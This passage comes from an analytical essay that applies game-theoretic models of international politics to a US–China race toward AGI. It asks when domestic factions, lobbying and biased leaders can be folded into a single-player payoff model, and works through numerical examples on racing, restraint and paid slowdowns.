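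Different goals would matter a great deal for the American decision. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies the belief that a rival is racing, or soon will be, as one of the assumptions behind the case for racing. The RAND formulas can show how much the decision depends on this belief if we hold the American payoffs at 10 for coming first and 2 for coming second, hold x at 0.3, and vary the Chinese payoffs.

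| China's payoff for coming first / second | Outcome if c = 1 | Outcome if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 2 | Both accelerate | Both accelerate, or both hold back |
| 10 / 8 | Both accelerate | Both accelerate, or both hold back |
| 5 / 6 | Only the United States accelerates | Both hold back |

Reducing China's first-mover advantage from 8 to 2 changes nothing in the table, because even a small benefit from coming first makes China accelerate once the United States has done so. The outcome changes if China would rather come second, perhaps because a follower can cheaply copy discoveries the leader paid for. The United States then races alone if the danger is 1, and has no reason to race if it is 2.

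China's plans may reflect what its leaders want or only what their resources allow. Transformer quotes Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, as saying that betting on ever more computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. A structural theorist would accept this explanation because it rests on relative power. In Moravcsik's terms, China may share the American preference but have chosen a different strategy. China's behaviour when chips become easier to get could help show which is true. Kahl reports that in December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its second most powerful AI chip to approved Chinese customers. If Beijing directed most of a much larger supply to factories and hospitals, that would suggest its preferences differ, while a large national project to train frontier models would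 suggest that scarcity had been holding it back.

Some analysts think the United States and China want the same thing. In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) accepts that most states are playing a different game, but considers the contest between these two "genuinely first-past-the-post".

### Who benefits from the idea of a national race

Other critics ask why Washington came to believe it was in a race with China. Transformer traces the idea through a decade of lobbying. Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times in support of requests ranging from faster construction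 of data centres to looser copyright rules. A political campaign fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz raised over $100 million for candidates friendly to the industry and also warned of Chinese superiority.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that the AI race is used to justify a "Regulation Sacrifice", the removal of safety rules in the hope of gaining speed. Abiri contends that this makes countries less secure, partly because leads in AI don't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems, for example, shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. In his view, the idea survives because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) makes a similar case against racing, and notes that one of Trump's first acts in office was to repeal basic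 safety reporting requirements.

The race may be real even if companies profit from saying so. The companies also disagree about what the race requires. Anthropic has called for tighter controls on chip exports so that China cannot build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by selling its technology to the world.

American policy has followed each of these views in turn. The Biden administration restricted chip sales, and the Trump administration relaxed the restrictions. Relative power alone does not easily explain this change, since a country whose lead is shrinking would be expected to guard its advantages more closely. The officials in charge had changed, and the new ones held different beliefs about AI. Several of Biden's advisers took seriously the view that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over everyone else,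 which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. Trump's adviser Sriram Krishnan, by contrast, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. In the RAND model, officials who hold the dominance doctrine would give A − B a much higher value than officials who expect AI to spread like electricity.

It is unclear from the policy change how much the companies' lobbying mattered, because presidents choose advisers who already agree with them. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, supported some of the organisations that shaped Biden's policy.

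A more radical version of the criticism is that the race to AGI takes place mainly among American companies. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion raised by Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI. Choosing Zhipu favours the argument. Roussel and colleagues respond to critics of a moratorium who cite Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes two races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. If American companies are racing mainly against each other, they would keep going even if China stopped, and a two-country model would be wrong about what a Chinese pause could achieve.

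### Setting the payoffs or acting against them

Domestic politics could affect an AI race by determining what each state wants, or by making a state act against its own interest. People often treat these as one claim, but a structural theorist can answer each differently.

If domestic politics determines what a state wants, the modeller can use it to set the state's payoffs and still solve the game as one between two unitary actors, as in the table of Chinese payoffs above. Liberal theory suits this approach. Moravcsik (2022) accepts that states live without a world government and generally choose sensible means to their ends, which is most of what a game theorist needs. On this reply, Kahl has given a reason to change some payoffs in the unitary model but not to replace it.

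The reply works for a single decision, although much of the explanation then lies in the payoff values. It works less well over a long race, because a model with fixed payoffs leaves out how the race itself changes domestic politics. If a government accelerates and its AI companies grow rich, the companies can spend more on elections and lobbying, and the next government may then value coming first more highly. A modeller could add a rule that acceleration in one period raises A − B in the next, but would have to study the companies and their influence to know what the rule should be.

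Elections can change the payoffs too. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing games about an AI race in which a new American president often abandoned the previous strategy. Replacing a Democrat with a Republican usually did particular damage to trust and agreements. The participants acted out their own ideas of how presidents behave, so the games are weak evidence about real presidents, but they illustrate how an election could undo RAND's threat to accelerate forever.

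The claim that domestic politics makes a state act against its own interest needs a definition of that interest. If the state's interest is whatever the government wants, no state can act against it. If it is the total gains and losses of everyone in the country, the leader who gives $1,000 to 10 supporters and forgoes a public good worth $20,000 has acted against it.

Roussel and colleagues concede the possibility in their remark about re-election, and their thresholds show when it would matter. Suppose the United States as a whole considers losing control of a superintelligence three times as bad as a safe win is good. For two equal states, with the values used earlier, a mutual pause is then stable, because 3 is above the threshold of 1.6. But suppose the governing party gives full weight to the prestige of leading and only half weight to a disaster that would probably happen after the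 next election. It will act as if the ratio were 1.5, and racing becomes the only equilibrium. If it also gives half weight to the benefits of winning, the ratio is still 3 and the pause remains stable. In this model, short-sightedness leads a government to race only if it discounts the disaster more than the benefits of winning.

A structural theorist can respond by replacing the country's payoffs with the governing party's. That may repair the prediction, but it damages the argument for a moratorium. By the reasoning of the critics whom Roussel and colleagues answer, a policy must serve a state's interest to be feasible, though that may not be sufficient. But once the government's payoffs differ from the country's, a policy can be feasible without serving the country's interest. A government might refuse a pause that would benefit the country, or adopt one that would harm the country because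 its supporters want it. Leaders whose stakes differ from their country's are the simplest case, since each country still has only one decision-maker.

Replacing the country's payoffs with those of one domestic actor is harder when several actors share power. Graham Allison described policy as the result of bargaining among government agencies, and Robert Putnam described negotiators who must satisfy people at home and abroad at once. Helen Milner later built a general argument on the sharing of power in *Interests, Institutions, and Information* (1997). She called states polyarchies, in which the executive, the legislature and interest groups divide the powers to propose, amend and approve policy. Interest groups also tell legislators what a proposal would do, which matters when the executive knows more than the legislators. Milner accepted that a unitary model is adequate if these actors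 want the same thing or if one of them holds all the power. Otherwise, policy depends on how far their preferences differ and which powers each one holds.

A single-player model can make the wrong prediction when the president most wants a pace of 6 and the legislature most wants 3. An analyst who sees the country move from 10 to 6 on the president's proposal might conclude that the country prefers a pace of 6. If the pace were 5 instead, the analyst would expect it to rise to 6. But the legislature would reject a proposal to raise it to 6 because 5 is closer to 3, so the pace would stay at 5, even though neither the president nor the legislature most wants 5.

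## When a divided state can still be treated as one player

Many divided governments choose consistently, and a modeller can treat those as one player without getting a different answer. This doesn't work for the country whose president and legislature would move it from a pace of 10 to 6 but would leave it at 5 if it started there, because no single ranking of policies fits both choices.

### Two meanings of "domestic politics matters"

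James Fearon's 1998 review uses two pairs of definitions to separate two claims scholars make when they say domestic politics matters. In each pair, S stands for a systemic theory and D for a domestic explanation.

A theory is systemic under S1 if it treats states as unitary, rational actors that consider what other states will do. An explanation is domestic under D1 if political interaction inside at least one state gives that state a worse foreign policy than a single rational actor would have chosen. S2 is stricter than S1, because a systemic theory must also leave out every difference between states except their relative power. D2 is broader than D1, because an explanation is also domestic if it relies on differences in institutions, culture, economic structure or leaders' goals, even if every state acts as one player.

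In the earlier case, China would rather come second in an AI race and the United States would rather come first. A two-player model with these payoffs is systemic under S1. It is domestic under D2 if the countries' goals differ for a reason other than relative power, such as what each ruling coalition wants from the technology. Waltz had something like S2 in mind when he complained that threats and motives don't belong in a structural theory. Moravcsik's claim that societies determine what states want is mostly a D2 claim, and a modeller can accept it while keeping one player per country.

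D1 is the bigger challenge to single-player models. Whether a policy is worse than it might have been still depends on whose gains and losses count, as does any claim that a state has acted against its own interest.

S1 allows a state to contain more than one actor. Fearon points out that a state full of agencies, parties and lobbies still counts as unitary if it acts as if it had one coherent set of goals. Game theorists who study international relations often make a similar assumption. Lake and Powell (1999), in *Strategic Choice in International Relations*, treat the choice of actors as a practical matter that depends on the question. They presume that interactions at one level, such as among ministries, combine in an orderly way into interactions at the next, such as among states. Whether interactions combine this way depends on how the government makes decisions.

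### Many advisers, one decision

Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, persuaded many readers that single-player models explain such events badly. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, replied that Allison had not tested those models fairly. The single player in his version has roughly one goal, decides once, faces no uncertainty and does not work out how its rival will respond.

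A rational player can have several goals. The Soviet leadership probably put missiles in Cuba mainly to improve the nuclear balance, but it may also have wanted to protect Cuba and to damage American prestige. A single player can weigh these aims against each other, so evidence that Moscow had all three does not show that a model needs a separate player for each.

Erratic behaviour is not evidence of several players either, because a single player may choose at random. Bendor and Hammond illustrate this with a game in which the United States inspects Cuba either intensively or casually, and the Soviet Union decides whether to install missiles. The Soviet Union wants to install them only if inspection is casual, and the United States wants to inspect intensively only if missiles are on the way. For any pair of fixed choices, one side would gain by switching, so in equilibrium both choose at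 random. An outsider who saw the inspections alternate might wrongly blame a dispute within the US government.

Allison also described American policy as the outcome of bargaining among officials, a result none of them may have intended. President Kennedy's advisers did argue, and Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, pressed unsuccessfully for an air strike. But Bendor and Hammond found nothing in Allison's account to suggest that Kennedy preferred another option to the naval blockade he chose. If the blockade was his preference, a model with Kennedy as the only American player would predict the same decision as one that included all his advisers.

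A president appoints senior officials and can dismiss them, so he often doesn't need to bargain with them. They can force him to bargain mainly when they have allies elsewhere, especially in Congress, and he lacks supporters to counter them. Even a bitter argument among officials may come from different beliefs about how to reach a shared goal rather than from conflicting goals, and persuasion can settle such an argument.

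Adding actors to a model doesn't by itself change what it predicts. Bendor and Hammond insist that a modeller who replaces one decision-maker with several must also specify whether their goals conflict, how rational they are and what each knows. If their goals agree, the result may be very simple. The US Navy had several teams work independently on a key component of the Polaris missile, to improve the odds that at least one would finish on time. If each of three teams has a 50 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. A rival planning against the missile needs only that figure and can ignore the separate teams.

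### Competing groups that add up to one player

A state is harder to treat as one player when its domestic groups have conflicting goals. In a 1988 paper, the political scientist Christopher Achen examined whether a state with bureaucratic politics can be represented as a unitary rational actor. According to O'Neill's *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (1990), Achen gave conditions on a state's decision-making process under which the state acts as if it had a utility function, even though competing domestic groups determine what it does. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and an actor that has one always chooses the available option with the highest number, or the highest expected number if the result is uncertain.

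In general, a process behaves this way only if its choices are complete and transitive. Completeness means that it can compare any two outcomes. Transitivity means that if it chooses a pause over a moderate pace, and a moderate pace over a sprint, it also chooses a pause over a sprint. When results are uncertain, it must also treat risks consistently. For example, if it prefers one option to another, adding the same chance of a third outcome to both should not reverse the preference.

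The economist John Harsanyi had proved a related theorem in 1955. Suppose that each member of a group treats risks consistently, that the group as a whole does too, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

A utility function can represent a government's choices only if the government's decision process meets the conditions. Even then, the government may not serve the national interest, since one that always obeyed a single lobby would also be consistent. An analyst who knows that a utility function exists still does not know its values or whether they will stay the same after an election.

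Competing groups can be treated as one player in the RAND model, where a country gains by accelerating alone if (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c. In this example, x is again 0.3, and each country contains an AI industry and a public. The industry gets 14 from coming first (A) and 2 from coming second (B), and puts the danger (c) at 1. The public gets 6 from coming first and 2 from coming second, and puts the danger at 3. The table shows each group's expected payoff and the groups' weighted average for two sets of weights.

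| This country | Its rival | Industry | Public | Equal weights | Industry weight 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated | Baseline | 9.4 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| Baseline | Baseline | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 7 | 1 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 4.6 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 3.5 |

With equal weights, each country does better to hold back if its rival holds back (6 against 5.6) and to accelerate if its rival accelerates, so the countries face a coordination game. If the industry's weight is 75 percent, accelerating is better in both cases and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes from one to the other when the industry's weight passes about 61 percent.

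The single-player model can produce the same results without including the industry or the public. Its formula gives the equal-weights column when A = 10, B = 2 and c = 2, and the last column when A = 12, B = 2 and c = 1.5. Every payoff is a sum of A, B and c, each multiplied by a fixed probability, so averaging the two groups' payoffs gives the same numbers as averaging A, B and c first. Politics has changed which game the countries play, but only by changing the values of A, B and c.

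The groups can even hold different beliefs. Suppose the industry thinks that a country holding back against a racing rival would come first 10 percent of the time, while the public thinks 40 percent. With equal weights, the industry's gain of 3.8 from accelerating alone and the public's loss of 2.6 average out to a gain of 0.6, so the country accelerates. The simple average of the two beliefs, 25 percent, would give a gain of zero. The right figure is 17.5 percent, which weights each group's belief by what it stands to gain from coming first instead of second. One player with x = 0.175 matches the divided country in all four cases.

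Majority voting can also make a divided state act as a single player. Suppose three officials have ideal paces of 2, 5 and 9, and each prefers whichever option is closer to their ideal. If any of them can propose a change, a pace of 5 wins at least two of the three votes against every alternative, so the government acts as if the middle official ruled alone. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the same result holds for any odd number of voters with such preferences along a single scale.

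### Where the equivalence fails

The weighted average works only if the weights stay the same whatever the rival does. Suppose that the industry and the public have equal influence while a rival is racing, because the race alarms voters. When the rival pauses, voters lose interest and the industry's weight rises to 0.75. An analyst who measured the groups' influence during the race would use A = 10 and c = 2, and would expect the country to pause if the rival did. But after the rival pauses, accelerating is worth 7.5 and holding back is worth 7, so the country accelerates. Influence could also shift the other way, if the pause discredits people who had warned about the rival.

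A modeller could still reproduce this behaviour with four payoffs for a single player. But the value of coming first would have to be 12 when the rival holds back and 10 when it accelerates, and the single-player model contains no explanation for that difference.

Private information can also make a divided state act differently from a single player, because a single player cannot hide a fact from itself. Suppose a government with A = 10 and B = 2 accelerates against a cautious rival only if the danger is below 1.6. The danger is either 1 or 3, with equal probability, and only the country's leading laboratory knows which. The laboratory wants to accelerate in both cases, so it always reports a low danger and the government learns nothing from the report. The government therefore acts on the average danger, 2, and holds back. If it knew the true danger, it would accelerate when the danger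 was 1, which is half the time.

In this example, a model with an uninformed single player predicts the pace just as well. But it does not show that the government could change its own behaviour by sending inspectors into the laboratory or protecting employees who speak out. Better information would make the country in this example race more often, because the government now holds back in some cases where it would find the danger acceptable.

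Bendor and Hammond think that presidents have ways to deal with such ignorance. A president who has a wide network of informants and attends closely to one problem can learn a good deal about it. Subordinates gain the most influence from hidden knowledge when the president does not realise that anything is missing. A president's ignorance can also cause trouble when everyone wants the same thing. At the height of the missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace while Kennedy was trying to avoid a war. Soviet leaders who assumed that one player controlled every American aircraft might have taken the flight for a deliberate move.

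Treating the state as one player also assumes that no one inside it acts alone. A firm that sets its own pace in AI development would break that assumption. The government itself can also be divided. *Foreign Policy by Coalition*, by Hagan, Everts and colleagues, describes governing coalitions of politically independent actors in which no single group or person has the authority to commit the state. A rival therefore can't treat talks with one member of such a coalition as talks with the country.

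Even limited independence can be enough. In *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, Jo (2010) models an agency in which a subordinate sets a policy and the boss can change it, but doing so takes time and effort. To put numbers on Jo's example, suppose the subordinate most wants a pace of 3, the boss most wants a pace of 7, and the boss will overrule the subordinate only if that brings the pace more than 3 points closer to 7.

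If the options are 3 and 5, the subordinate picks 3 and the boss lets it stand, because a gain of 2 points is not worth the trouble of intervening. If the options are 5 and 7, the subordinate picks 5 and the boss lets it stand for the same reason. But if the options are 3 and 7, the boss intervenes to gain 4 points, and the agency ends up at 7. The agency has chosen 3 over 5, 5 over 7, and 7 over 3. No utility function can produce those choices, because it would have to rank 3 both above and below 7.

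This is a problem for the common practice of treating an agency's goals as a weighted average of its head's and its civil servants' goals. Jo argues that the practice has no theoretical foundation once the head lacks full control, and the example shows how wrong it can be. When any pace is available, the subordinate sets it at 4, the slowest that the boss will tolerate. A new boss who wanted 8 would get 5. But bosses who wanted 4, 5 or 6 would all get 3, whereas a weighted average would rise with the boss's preferred pace. A legislature that wants a pace of 5 should therefore appoint someone who wants 8, since a boss who shared its view would accept 3.

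Votes can cycle in the same way. Suppose that three factions choose among a pause, matching the rival's pace, and a sprint:

| Faction | Most preferred | Next | Least preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks | Sprint | Match | Pause |
| Moderates | Match | Pause | Sprint |
| Opponents of half measures | Pause | Sprint | Match |

A sprint beats matching by two votes to one, matching beats a pause, and a pause beats a sprint. If the factions first vote between a sprint and matching, and then put the winner against a pause, the pause wins. If they first vote between a pause and a sprint, they end up matching the rival. Whoever sets the order of the votes can get any of the three results. According to Bendor and Hammond, the structure of a bureaucracy can have a similar effect, because it determines which proposals officials compare with each other. A foreign observer who saw only the final policy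 would learn little about what the country would choose next time.

### A test for added actors

A modeller who relaxes the unitary assumption can solve the model with and without the added actor and compare the results. The added actor may do one or more of four things:

1. It may only rename a parameter, in which case a single player with suitable numbers gives the same predictions.
2. It may move a threshold, so that the switch from racing to possible restraint comes at a different value.
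3. It may reverse the direction of an effect, so that a change that favoured restraint in the single-player model now favours racing, or the other way round.
4. It may create or remove an equilibrium or a policy lever, meaning something that a government, a rival or a treaty designer could change to get a different result.

Adding an industry and a public with fixed weights that nobody can observe only renames A and c. Including them may make a story about the country more convincing, but the modeller has to choose more numbers and gets no new prediction. Bendor and Hammond raised a similar objection to Allison's bargaining model, which includes so many influences, down to officials' personalities, that it yields hardly any predictions. They would have preferred a model with perhaps two influences, the domestic political environment and the hierarchy inside the executive branch.

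A new parameter that moves a threshold is useful only if someone can measure it independently of the behaviour the model is supposed to explain. Suppose a country with a cautious rival holds back. With A − B equal to 8, the single-player model implies that c is at least 1.6, and the two-group model implies that the industry's weight is below about 61 percent. If the country had accelerated, the analyst could have lowered c or raised the weight. Each model fits either outcome, so someone who sees only the country's behaviour has no reason to prefer the model with more actors.

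The model with two groups can be tested if the industry's weight can be estimated from seats on legislative committees, campaign spending and votes on other technology bills. If that evidence puts the weight at 50 percent before an election and 75 percent afterwards, the model predicts a change from possible restraint to racing before anyone has seen the pace change. The estimate has to be precise, however. If it only places the weight between 50 and 75 percent, the model cannot predict whether restraint is possible, because the threshold lies within that range.

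Domestic politics are harder to imitate by adjusting a number in a one-player model when they reverse the direction of an effect. In a coordination game, a rival's pause makes it more attractive to pause in return. In the example where voters lose interest once the rival pauses, the rival's pause leads a country that would have reciprocated to race instead. A modeller can see this risk without knowing the industry's exact weight, but still needs evidence that influence shifts in this way.

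Adding an actor can also create possibilities that don't exist between two unitary states. O'Neill describes a Cold War game by Brito and Intriligator with six players: the government, voters and military-industrial complex of each superpower. The American and Soviet military-industrial complexes can't collude directly, but each knows how to act to advance their shared goals. A model with one player per country can't represent interests shared by parts of rival states.

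In *Modeling Domestic Politics in International Law Scholarship*, Linos and Hsiang (2014) found that major conclusions about odious debt change radically when scholars separate officials from the voters they are supposed to serve. Odious debt is money that a ruler borrows without the people's consent and does not use for their benefit. In a unitary model, the same actor borrows and repays. If rulers and citizens are separate actors, the citizens may have to repay money they never received, and a rule about which loans a successor government must honour becomes a possible policy tool.

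Whether a model needs to include a domestic actor depends on the question it is meant to answer. Brehm and Gates (2015), in *Bureaucratic Politics Arising from, Not Defined by, a Principal-Agency Dyad*, favour studying the individuals in an agency because this makes the mechanisms specific and verifiable. They accept that treating the agency as a whole hides its internal conflicts but can explain its overall performance very well. Someone who wants to predict how fast a country's AI programme will advance may need to know only the country's average behaviour, but someone designing inspections has to know who inside the country holds the information.

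The effect can also depend on the size of a parameter. Suppose that voters punish their government for accelerating, which lowers the government's payoff by k, and that A = 10, B = 2, c = 1 and x = 0.3 in both countries. The government accelerates against a cautious rival only if 1.6 > 1 + k, and against an accelerating rival only if 1.6 > k. The danger c does not appear in the second condition, as before, but k remains because voters punish only what their own government does.

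If k is below 0.6, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma and the voters don't change the outcome. If k is between 0.6 and 1.6, it becomes a coordination game, which a greater danger could also have produced. Above 1.6, holding back is best whatever the rival does, so mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium. Raising c can never have that effect. An analyst could get it in the single-player model by making B larger than A, but that would mean the country wanted to come second. An analyst who knows about the voters can add k to the single player's payoffs, so the state still counts as unitary under S1.

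## Leaders whose stakes differ from their country's

Voters who punish acceleration make a leader more cautious, but other private stakes can have the opposite effect. A president may get much of the glory for winning an AI race and bear little of the damage from an accident. The best-known formal treatment of such leaders is Jackson and Morelli's *Political Bias and War* (2007). It assumes that one person, who may be a monarch, a general or the median voter, decides for each country, and it examines when that person would fight even though the country would do better not to.

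### A leader's share of the gains and losses

A leader's political bias is the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country has at risk. A ruler who owns 5 percent of the country's wealth and would keep 10 percent of the spoils has a bias of 2. An unbiased leader has a bias of 1. A leader who would lose office after a defeat may give extra weight to losses and so have a bias below 1. The gains can include fame or power as well as money.

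In the model, war destroys a fraction d of each country's wealth, and the winner seizes a fraction g of what the loser owned. Write H for the wealth of the leader's own country, R for its rival's wealth, p for the chance of winning and β for the leader's bias. The leader wants war if

βpgR > [d + (1 − p)g]H.

The left side is the expected spoils multiplied by the leader's bias, and the right side is the expected loss. In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, each country has wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning, d is 0.1 and g is 0.4. The expected spoils are 20 and the expected loss is 30, so a leader wants war only if β is above 1.5. If the chance of winning falls to one in four, the spoils fall to 10 and the loss rises to 40, but a leader with β above 4 still wants to fight. Jackson and Morelli suggest this is one reason weak countries sometimes attack strong ones.

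### When no payment can prevent a war

Countries can also pay each other to stay at peace, with money, territory or trade concessions. If both leaders are unbiased, the countries can enforce a treaty, and war would destroy some wealth, then some payment will always prevent war. Suppose one country has wealth of 50 and the other 100, with the same values of d and g and an even chance of winning. The poorer country expects to win 20 and lose 15, so it gains 5 by attacking. The richer country expects to win 10 and lose 30, so it loses 20 overall. If the richer country pays the poorer one any amount between 5 and 20, both are better off than if they fought. The range is 15 wide because war would destroy 15, a tenth of their combined wealth.

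A leader's bias can rule out a deal even when both countries would do better with one. In the example with two equal countries, an unbiased leader will pay up to 10 to avoid war, while a leader with bias β requires at least 20 − 30/β to give it up. That minimum is 5 for a bias of 2, 10 for a bias of 3 and 14 for a bias of 5, so above 3 no payment satisfies both sides. If both leaders have a bias above 1.5, both want war and no payment can prevent it.

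Jackson and Morelli suggest this may explain why democracies rarely fight each other, assuming that democratic leaders tend to be less biased. But the risk of war in their model depends on the leaders' bias, so two democracies with sufficiently biased leaders could go to war. An analyst who assumes that a democracy will be careful with AI is therefore also assuming that its leader is not too biased.

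### Why a country might choose a hawk

A citizen with ordinary stakes may still prefer a biased leader, because the other country must pay more to avoid war with such a leader. Suppose each of the two equal countries can choose a leader with a bias of 1 (unbiased) or 2. If both choose 1, neither pays anything. If only one chooses 2, it receives 5 from the other. If both choose 2, they fight, and each loses 10 on average. Each country therefore does best with a biased leader if the other's leader is unbiased, and with an unbiased leader who pays if the other's is biased. Jackson and Morelli find that when the countries know each other's strength, there is always an equilibrium without war in which at least one country has a biased leader.

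War becomes possible if the countries choose leaders before they know how much a war would yield. In another of the paper's examples, g is either 0.4 or 0.6. A leader with a bias of 2 obtains a payment of 5 if g is 0.4 and 10 if it is 0.6. A leader with a bias of 3 obtains 10 if g is 0.4, but goes to war if it is 0.6. The more aggressive leader is the better choice if the chance that g is 0.4 is above 80 percent, so a country might accept a risk of war of almost 20 percent for a larger payment. Jackson and Morelli conclude that enforceable treaties may be an indirect cause of war, because they reward countries for choosing such leaders.

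Krainin and Slinkman (2017), in *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, extend the model to a leader who stays in power for a long time. They find that a country able to select its leader always selects one biased towards war. If power is unevenly distributed, it may select one who eventually leads it into war. War sometimes starts only after a long delay, so a few peaceful years under a hawkish leader are weak evidence that the bias is harmless.

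### Paying the people who would lose from peace

Jackson and Morelli accept that war would not occur if everyone involved, including the leaders, could make binding payments to one another. Davis, in *War as a Redistributive Problem*, builds a different model around this point. One domestic group receives whatever war brings and another receives whatever peace brings. The government may care more about one group, and can afterwards tax one to compensate the other. If no value is lost in the transfer, the government chooses peace even if it gives the group that gains from war 100 times as much weight, because peace leaves more to share out. Unequal influence can cause war only if some value is lost through taxation, administration or political embarrassment. Davis calls these losses redistributive frictions.

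The same reasoning applies to an AI agreement. Suppose a slowdown is worth 10 to the public and costs the AI industry 6, and the government gives the industry three times as much weight as the public. Without compensation, the government counts a gain of 10 and a loss of 18, and refuses. If no money is lost in the transfer, it can move 7 from the public to the industry and leave both better off. But if half of any payment is lost, even taking all 10 from the public gives the industry only 5, and the government still refuses. With equal weights, it would have signed without compensating anyone. In this example, the industry's extra influence blocks the deal only if more than 40 percent of the compensation is lost.

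Davis's argument also limits what selectorate theory can show. The leader who gave 10 supporters $1,000 each instead of providing a public good worth $20,000 could have provided the good, taxed away the benefit and given each supporter $2,000. The theory's prediction depends on the leader being unable to do this.

Frictions can also discourage war. If a government cannot easily tax the people who gain from war, the rest of the country has less reason to want one. Davis finds that when the government is also unsure how much its rival will concede, giving more weight to these people can even make war less likely, if compensation leaves them better off at peace.

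A leader who expects to lose office is particularly hard to compensate. The compensation would have to come after the leader had lost power, when others would have little reason to keep their promise to provide it. For example, a president who thinks "losing to China" would mean losing the next election cannot rely on voters for a reward afterwards.

### A biased leader in the RAND game

Bias has a simpler effect in Abraham and colleagues' game. With A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.3 and c = 2, a country with a cautious rival does better to hold back, because accelerating brings it a benefit of 1.6 and a harm of 2. A leader who receives the full benefit but bears only half the harm gains 1.6 and loses 1, and so accelerates. The rival then does better to accelerate too, so one biased leader is enough to leave both countries with 4 instead of the 6 they would have had under mutual restraint.

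In general, a leader accelerates against a cautious rival when β(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c. With these numbers, the country's policy changes when the bias exceeds 1.25.

A leader's bias can also favour restraint. If c is 1, the country gains by accelerating alone. But a leader who expects to be blamed for an accident counts the harm double, compares 1.6 with 2, and holds back. This fear does not produce restraint when the rival is already racing.

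A modeller can get all of these results with a single player by changing c from 2 to 1, or from 1 to 2. The leader's bias only moves a threshold here. An analyst might estimate the bias in advance from the leader's shares in AI companies or the time left before the leader retires.

### When a paid slowdown has no acceptable price

Bias matters more in negotiations. Suppose a frontrunner has a 70 percent chance of winning a race against a laggard, with A = 10, B = 2 and c = 1 for both. If they race, the frontrunner can expect 6.6 and the laggard 3.4. An enforceable slowdown would let the laggard catch up, giving each country an even chance and an expected 6. The frontrunner needs a payment of at least 0.6 to agree, and the laggard would pay up to 2.6. The gap between these amounts is 2 because a slowdown spares each country a harm of 1. If both countries value coming first equally, unbiased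 leaders can find a payment both will accept for any positive c.

Bias applies to gains and losses relative to a slowdown, which is worth 6. Coming first in the race is a gain of 4 and coming second is a loss of 4. The frontrunner's expected gain is 2.8 and its expected loss, including the harm, is 2.2. The laggard's are 1.2 and 3.8. A leader with a bias of 2 gives gains, including any payment received, twice the weight of losses.

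| Frontrunner's leader | Laggard's leader | Least the frontrunner accepts | Most the laggard pays | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Unbiased | 0.6 | 2.6 | Yes |
| Bias of 2 | Unbiased | 1.7 | 2.6 | Yes |
| Bias of 2 | Bias of 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | No |

If one leader is biased, the slowdown goes ahead at a higher price, so the frontrunner's voters have a reason to elect a hawk even if they want a slowdown. If both are biased, no price is acceptable to both leaders, although many prices would benefit both countries. Liu (2021), in *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining*, also finds that bias affects the scope for peace by changing what a state expects from war.

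A model that treats each country as a single player can also produce a failed negotiation, if the frontrunner values first place much more than the laggard does. But when countries can pay each other freely and enforce the deal, negotiation fails in that model only if racing is better for the two countries combined. Biased leaders can race even when both countries lose by it. With such leaders, a treaty designer can also try other incentives, such as offering them more personal credit for an agreement. Jackson and Morelli think payments directly to a leader could be more effective than payments to the country, although a strong enough bias would make those fail too.

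### Leaders who will soon leave office

A leader's remaining time in office can create a bias even if the leader has no private stake in AI. In the repeated RAND game, p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. With c = 1 and the same interim returns at every pace, the threat of permanent racing sustains restraint between two countries that each act as a single player if p is above 0.375.

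Suppose a leader cares only about what happens during their own time in office, and has probability r of still being there next round. The punishment matters to this leader only if AGI has not yet arrived and the leader is still in office, so restraint requires pr to be above 0.375. If AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round, the leader needs more than a 75 percent chance of staying in office. A leader in their final round in office has r = 0 and accelerates, whatever the value of p. A leader who cared just as much about a catastrophe after retirement would behave like the single player.

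A short term can also favour restraint, depending on the returns each pace brings before AGI arrives. Suppose p is 0.9 and the leader is in the final round of their term, so AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in that round. Accelerating against a cautious rival improves the expected result by 0.6 if AGI arrives, so it is worth 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. If the baseline pace raises interim returns by 0.1, perhaps because the country spends less on data centres, holding back is worth 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The leader holds back because the savings come now, while the benefits of winning would probably come after the term ends.

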